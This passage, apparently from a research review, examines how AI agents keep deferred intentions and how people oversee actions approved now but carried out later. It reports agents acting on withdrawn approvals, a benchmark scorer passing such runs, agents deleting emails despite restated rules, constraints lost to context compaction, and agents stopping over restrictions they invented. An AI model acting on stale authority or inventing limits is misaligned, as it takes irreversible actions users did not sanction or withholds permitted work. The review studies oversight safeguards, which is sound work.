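With the boost, the search placed the right instruction among its top five results in 95 of 96 tasks, up from 41. It succeeded in 21 of the 22 hard tasks, all of which ordinary search had failed. The method adds almost no computation because the search doesn't need to run a language model.

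The result depends on a perfect ledger. Groff built it from the test's own annotations, so it already contained every commitment and identified the right note. The experiment mainly tested whether a boost of 30% was large enough. In practice, a model would have to recognise the commitments in conversation, which models often fail to do. The rules for determining when a commitment is due also matched only 13 of 16 reworded triggers.

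In 53 tasks, the user had already dealt with the matter. The search checked the ledger's status field and boosted none of those instructions. Without that check, it would have treated all 53 as due.

### Rules, hooks and schedulers outside the model

Software can also test a trigger without waiting for a search. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) notes that major AI coding tools already let people write instructions that apply only to certain files. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, can add guidance when a particular keyword appears. Because people write these rules in advance, the rules don't capture instructions that a user gives halfway through a job. The paper proposes letting the agent write its own notes, with triggers based on files, parts of the code, meaning, events or time.

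*Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a system that attaches "hooks" to saved notes. A language model turns a note into a condition that code can check. For the note "run unit tests before deploying this project", the hook can run just before a deployment command and show the agent the note.

This would suit the ban on deletions better than a record with a trigger and an action. A hook could check every delete command and return the user's words before the command runs. But the hook only reminds the agent, which could still run the command. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a stronger check, which blocks actions that conflict with its ledger or still need the user's confirmation. If the check fails, however, the original action goes ahead, which is a poor default when that action would delete a company's records.

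A scheduler is still the natural choice for the Friday shutdown. It can wake the agent, like the students' alarm, or run the command itself, like their scheduled email. Tang and colleagues told assistants not to report "reminder set" unless the scheduling tool confirmed it. An intention store could apply the same rule by marking an intention as scheduled only after the scheduler confirms it.

### Does ordinary retrieval help or hurt?

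Zhao and Wu found that adding similarity search lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score on *PM-Bench* from 67.7% to 46.5%. On the same test, Bei and colleagues found that it raised Sonnet's score from 52.2% to 66.2%. The full set of results, ordered by the score without memory, suggests one reason:

| Model | No memory | With similarity search | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 67.7% | 46.5% | −21.2 |
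| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.4% | 48.8% | −8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 66.2% | +14.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 51.8% | 60.7% | +8.9 |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 52.0% | +4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 47.9% | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 55.4% | +13.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8% | 41.5% | +1.7 |
| Gemma-E2B | 4.2% | 6.6% | +2.4 |

Search hurt the two models that did best without it and helped the other seven. A model that already uses the conversation well may benefit only a little from retrieved notes, and the harm from outdated ones may outweigh that benefit. But both models that got worse were tested in Zhao and Wu's experiments, so a difference in method could also explain the pattern.

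With search, DeepSeek-Chat's false alarms rose from 5 to 46, which Zhao and Wu attribute to outdated notes, while Sonnet's barely changed. This difference suggests that the two versions of search may have stored different text or presented it to the model differently.

The "no memory" agents may not have been equivalent either. Zhao and Wu's agents could reason from the ongoing dialogue, but Bei and colleagues do not say how much earlier dialogue their agents received. Sonnet's 52.2% is surprisingly low compared with the 64.4% that Liu and Gabriel reported for the older Llama 3.3 70B without help. If Sonnet received less of the week's dialogue, search could have restored instructions it otherwise lacked, while DeepSeek-Chat would have had less to recover.

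No model appears in both papers, so the published figures can't show whether the model or the method explains the conflicting results. Testing both DeepSeek-Chat and Sonnet with the full dialogue, with retrieved notes alone, and with the two together would answer that. Until then, neither paper justifies a general claim that retrieval helps or harms prospective memory.

### Missing structure or too small a model?

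Zhao and Wu use their results to argue that agents fail at prospective memory largely because they lack a suitable structure. They put the claim in two strengths. In one passage they call the gap "architectural as well as a scale gap", and in another they describe the errors as "consistent with missing structure rather than insufficient model scale". The argument runs as follows:

1. Managing a pending intention mostly means keeping a few fields up to date, which takes little open-ended reasoning.
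2. Small models can do narrow tasks with fixed fields well, as research on tool use has found.
3. Large models without this structure still perform poorly, with a best published score of 65.1%.
4. A small model with the structure performs well, as Gemma did with 66.2%.
5. The missing structure therefore explains much of the failure.

Premise 3 rests on a misleading comparison. The 65.1% figure is an average over eight models, four of which have between 8 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no help, almost matching GPT-5.4's best score of 79.1%. With the store, Gemma beat the average but scored about 13 points below both GPT models, while DeepSeek-Chat scored about 4 points above them.

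Gemma's rise from 4.2% to 66.2% seems to be the strongest evidence for premise 4, but the store's structure may not be the only cause. Zhao and Wu note that Gemma's results collapse when it receives more text than it can use reliably. The store gives it a short list, so simply shortening the prompt might have helped too. Qwen3-8B's scores without help were similar in the two papers, but it did better with Liu and Gabriel's optional heartbeat (71.9%) than with the store (57.2%), at least in these single runs.

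The results on tasks with changed instructions weaken the case for premise 1. The store has a step designed specifically for such changes, yet the four models still missed between 22% and 78% of these tasks. Qwen3-8B missed as many as it did without the store. Code can easily update the record once a model recognises that a message postpones an intention, but recognising this is difficult, and DeepSeek-Chat did it much better than Gemma. A structured store evidently does not remove the need for a capable model, though size alone is a poor guide to capability. Qwen3.5-4B beat the larger Qwen3-8B, and Zhao and Wu attribute this to Qwen3.5-4B's design for agentic work.

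The store also matches the test unusually closely. *PM-Bench* represents each task with a trigger, an action and a status, and it changes tasks by cancelling, overriding or rescheduling them. The store has the same three fields and allows the same three changes. This is not cheating, because any sensible store would need something similar. But it is unclear how the store would handle an instruction such as "tell Dana unless the auditor objects", or a message that only implies a change of plan.

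All of the store's results come from that one simulated week. The program that built the week can generate others, so Zhao and Wu could fairly easily check whether the gains carry over. They have also not yet tested the store's steps separately, so nobody knows which ones produced the gains.

Recording these fields does not seem to be enough on its own. Liu and Gabriel's to-do ledger also listed each task with its time or cue and its status, but it raised the average score by only 2.8 points. Unlike the intention store, the ledger was limited to five items and had no code to maintain it. The store also makes many extra model calls. Any of these differences could help explain the ledger's small gain.

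The weaker version of the claim holds despite these objections, because all four models improved by between 12.7 and 62 points with the store and no further training. The results don't establish the stronger version, that scale is not the problem, since DeepSeek-Chat still led Gemma by 16.7 points when both used the store.

A direct test would run small and large models on the same new weeks with no store, with the typed store, and with free-text notes plus an equal number of extra model calls. If the typed store beat the notes for models of every size, the gain would come from its structure. If the notes did just as well, the gain would come mainly from giving the model more chances to reconsider.

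## Overseeing actions that are approved now and carried out later

A store can keep an instruction for weeks, but it can't ensure that the person who approved an action would still approve it. Suppose the user writes on Wednesday, "Delete the old tables on Sunday night, but keep the 2019 invoices for the auditor." On Sunday night the user is asleep. By then the finance team may have found that one of its reports still uses the old tables, and a summary may have omitted the exception for the invoices. If the agent had deleted the tables right after the approval, the user could have watched, and both would have had the same facts and conditions available.

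A user who writes "wait until I confirm" also takes on a pending intention to confirm, and may forget it. In *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, Dismukes and Nowinski describe a controller at Los Angeles airport who in 1991 told a commuter aircraft to wait on a runway while she directed other aircraft across its far end. One of them was on the wrong radio frequency, which caused delays, and she forgot to clear the commuter aircraft for take-off. It was still waiting as instructed when an airliner landing on the same runway hit it.

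### Three failures as the overseer sees them

| Failure | Example from the migration | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't act | The user confirms the deletion, and the agent never does it | Nothing changes |
| The agent acts too early | The agent deletes the tables before the user confirms | The tables are missing, if anyone looks |
| The agent acts on an outdated approval | The user confirms on Wednesday, finance objects on Friday, and the agent deletes on Sunday | An approval, followed by the approved action |

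If an agent never carries out an approved action, the user will notice only if they remember to expect a result. An agent that promised a reminder it could not send looks the same as one waiting for the right time to send it. Someone can usually still carry out the action late.

When an agent acts too early, it leaves evidence, but the evidence often appears only after the damage is done. Summer Yue saw her emails disappearing because she was watching, but a company might not open its old tables for months.

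An outdated approval is the hardest to spot because the records look correct. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, took three customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent made its first change. Four of the five models made the change in all three attempts. The benchmark's official scorer gave all 12 runs full marks because it checks only the final state of the database. The fifth model, a small Qwen, rarely finished the tasks even when permission was not withdrawn. No model that received a notice of the withdrawal made the change.

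An approval can also go out of date without anyone withdrawing it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that approves an invoice payment before the company puts the vendor on a blocklist. Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after a relevant change, such as somebody rewriting a script that the user had approved running. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments it hadn't displayed. The advisories show that real products have had the problem, but not how often it occurs.

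### Why an instruction to wait is not enough

The case against relying on "wait until I confirm", when only the agent's context contains it, has six premises:

1. Nothing except the model's own output stops the action. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic makes the same distinction: instructions influence what the model attempts, but they don't change what the software allows.
2. On a long job, the instruction can drop out of the context. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that compaction can remove a boundary such as "don't push until I review".
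3. A model can break the instruction while it is still there. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent sometimes deleted emails even after the user restated the rule.
4. The user usually can't tell that the instruction has stopped working until the agent acts. An agent that has lost the ban on deletions copies tables just as it did before.
5. People often put actions on hold because they can't undo them.
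6. A safeguard for an irreversible action should still work when the model forgets or misreads something.

The instruction alone is therefore not a dependable safeguard for irreversible actions. The first and fifth premises are hard to dispute, and there is evidence for the second, third and fourth. The sixth is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a company might reject it if failures were rare enough. But small risks accumulate over a long job. An agent with an independent 99% chance of following the instruction on each occasion would break it at least once in about 40% of jobs with 50 such occasions. The argument doesn't apply to actions that are easy to reverse. An instruction in the chat is probably enough to stop an agent from renaming a draft too soon.

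Newer models may be more reliable, but they can still lose rules. In Salle and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries dropped far fewer rules than the other models' did. The inbox experiment used gpt-oss-120b, so its failure rates may greatly overstate how often current agents fail. Even so, the Opus summaries omitted about one rule in six, which could include a rule that protects a company's records.

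A longer context window can make compaction unnecessary for any job that fits inside it, so the second premise would no longer apply to that job. The third premise still would, since a long context can weaken the effect of an instruction that remains in it. Wang and colleagues couldn't afford to test windows of a million tokens, as their experiment with 220,000-token conversations and a small commercial model had already cost about $800.

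Reminders and firmer wording are the remaining ways to try to preserve an instruction given in the chat. Wang and colleagues found that, with one model and summary prompt, calling a constraint important and stating that it applied to the whole session raised the share of constraints that survived compaction from 9.1% to 24.1%. Having software restore the exact words after every compaction, as Chen did, works far better, but the instruction then no longer exists only in the context. The model can also still fail to follow it.

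### Having the tool wait for the person

The more direct remedy is to block the tool from running until a person approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a pattern in which a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the run pauses and the software saves its state. After the person decides, the same run continues from that point. Cloudflare offers an approval step that can last for months without keeping the agent running. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found some form of approval during a run in 15 production systems.

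Such a rule doesn't depend on the model's memory. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if a rule tells Claude Code to ask before a certain action, the user is prompted in every mode, including the one that skips nearly all other checks. If nobody can answer because the run is unattended, the software denies the action. OpenAI likewise advises developers of cybersecurity agents to block an action if the review times out. In the migration example, the old tables would stay in place on Sunday night if the agent needed an answer while the user was asleep. The agent would have failed to act, but the user could fix that on Monday.

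The rule depends on who reads the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

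Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many of those plans only because they wanted a different one, but they evidently don't approve everything automatically. The user would probably do better with one request listing every table the agent means to delete than with 300 separate requests.

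A single broad approval has a different weakness. It can cover actions taken long after the person gave it. OpenAI lets developers approve a tool for the rest of a run, so approving one harmless deletion on Monday could also approve another deletion the following Sunday in the same run. The coding agent Devin partly avoids this by asking for approval of the plan and again of the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

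### Checking again just before the action

Whoever gives an approval early needs something to check that it still applies. Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents do this themselves. The prompt told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the experimenter withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agents received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often they completed the task without valid authority:

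| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider declined to answer some requests. The first column makes the models look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 cases without a signal the agents could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, though, Sonnet still went ahead 9 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 8 times.

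The other two columns fit the earlier findings on monitoring. The three strongest models almost always acted on a notice, which arrives in the agent's input. A status tool helps only if the agent checks it, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Gemma in 6. If finance objects on Friday, the user should therefore message the agent instead of updating a page it may never open.

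A stronger approach is for the service that carries out the action to check the approval when it does so. The model takes no part in this check, so it can't forget to do it. When Santos-Grueiro silently withdrew permission to publish code, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published it anyway in all 12 runs without the check. With the check, no code was published without permission, but this was guaranteed because the service applied the same rule that the experimenter used for scoring. It is more informative that the check blocked no legitimate changes in the main study and took less than a millisecond. After 11 of 12 refusals, the agents published to a test site that they had permission to use. Their instructions had named that site, so agents without such a fallback might cope less well.

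LangChain and OpenHands, two popular frameworks that Santos-Grueiro examined, run an approved action without reading the approval again. Claude Code's built-in prompt for repeated runs has a similar gap. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, the prompt permits an irreversible action if it continues something the transcript already authorized. An approval given on Wednesday would still be in the transcript on Sunday, even if the finance team had withdrawn it in between.

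The software has to check that the same approval covers the planned action and is still in force. Suppose the user approves deleting the tables on list 7. The agent then adds two tables to make list 8, and the user approves that list but later withdraws the second approval. If the software checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether the user ever approved list 8, the first check passes because of the approval for list 7. The second also passes, even though the user no longer approves deleting the tables on list 8.

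For the same reason, a log entry that reads "Alice approved" is not enough. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a record that ties each approval to the exact item, the evidence the reviewer saw, the policy at the time and the steps that led to the action. Software then compares this record with what the agent is about to do. They tested the idea only by reconstructing such records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, so it remains unproven on working agents. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* also marks an approval as used before the action starts, so that a crash or a lost reply can't lead to a second payment. It stopped every incorrect change its designers tried across 206 business tasks.

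Designers disagree about which facts should be current. If the policy changes during a pause, Akka, a software company, keeps the approvers who were responsible when the pause began, so that a new rule doesn't silently alter a decision already under way. That is reasonable for deciding who should answer, but it would be a poor rule for checking whether a vendor is on a blocklist, where the latest information matters most.

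### Lists, expiry dates and records of inaction

Aviation has longer experience with deferred steps. *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory* (Dismukes, 2006) reported that US investigators had found crew error to be a cause of 27 major airline accidents between 1987 and 2001. In 5 of them, the crew's accidental omission of a routine step played a pivotal role. Airline pilots are highly trained, so skill evidently doesn't prevent such omissions. The figure covers only accidents, so it doesn't measure how many omissions checklists catch.

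The way a crew uses a checklist matters too. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi describe an airline procedure in which the first officer went through a short checklist silently and from memory, then announced that it was complete. This relied on the same memory that the checklist was supposed to back up. An agent that ticks off its own to-do list and reports success has much the same problem. Loukopoulos and colleagues conclude that the key to preventing omissions was to reduce how many things crews had to remember while doing something else.

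Dismukes later discussed the same hazard in medicine. Surgical teams guard against one forgotten step by counting sponges and instruments before they close the wound, while a missing one is still easy to find. But in *Remembrance of Things Future*, Dismukes found relatively few studies of deferred tasks in real workplaces, so these practices are more useful as ideas to try with agents than as proof of what would work.

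An obvious equivalent for agents is a list of pending actions that the user can read and edit. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users ask to see their scheduled tasks and cancel any of them. For the migration, the list should also give the conditions, such as keeping the 2019 invoices, and the date of each approval. The user could then notice a lost exception on Saturday, before the agent acts. The list would have to come from the store or scheduler that triggers the actions, because a list that the model writes from memory could omit whatever the model has forgotten. Apparently nobody has measured whether such lists help people catch agents' mistakes.

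Expiry dates limit how long a forgotten approval can do harm. At AgentField, a small vendor, requests for approval expire after 72 hours unless the developer chooses another period. This stops a user from approving an old request late, but an approval the user has already given needs its own expiry date. A recurring task in Claude Code expires after seven days but runs one last time first. That final run would be wrong if the task deletes something, though it is harmless for a status check.

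An expiry date also doesn't replace a check. In one of Santos-Grueiro's designs, the approval service issues a single-use permit that, if unused, stays valid until it expires, even if the user withdraws approval. *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that research on automatic safety checks usually examines whether an action is acceptable at the time of the check, not how long that result stays valid. The right expiry period probably depends on how quickly the relevant facts change. No published test seems to show how expiry dates affect agents' mistakes or users' workload.

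A record of intentions that ended without action would make the first of the three failures easier to see. An entry might read, "Delete old tables: not done, approval withdrawn on Friday." Without such an entry, the user can't tell a proper cancellation from an oversight. For example, Anthropic notes that if a Claude Code session is closed when a one-time task comes due, resuming the session doesn't restore the task. The record should also give the reason, since agents in *OptionWorld* sometimes stopped because of restrictions they had invented, which a person could have corrected. This practice is also untested on agents.

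### When better memory makes a mistake last

An agent that reliably keeps its intentions will also keep mistaken ones. Menon and colleagues argue that the risks from deception and manipulation are currently limited because agents can't pursue a goal steadily over long contexts. Agents that resist goal drift would not have this limitation, and might also be harder to correct.

Their experiments offer some evidence on the second point. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which resisted pressure to drift, still switched goals when the system prompt changed. When a user message called for the opposite of the goal in the system prompt, both models followed the system prompt in every run. So a persistent agent can still accept correction, but perhaps only from whoever controls the system prompt. The operator may want this, but it would be a problem for a user who notices that the assigned goal is wrong and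 can only write in the chat. The experiments concerned share portfolios, so they can't show how an agent would defend a harmful aim.

Poor memory is also a bad safeguard, because it doesn't affect aims and restrictions equally. In the real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues studied, summaries lost limits on the agent far more often than requirements about what to build. An agent that forgets this way keeps working towards its goal after losing the instructions meant to restrain it. Improving memory for limits, cancellations and expiry dates would therefore reduce the danger, but improving memory only for tasks could increase it.

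Liu and Gabriel also warn that agents that get better at following reminders and monitoring their surroundings may bring over-automation, unnecessary monitoring and wasted resources. Automatic nudges in *PM-Bench* added far more false alarms than correct actions. If an agent asked for approval before each of those extra actions, most of its requests would be pointless, and the user might be approving them out of habit by the time one concerned the old tables.
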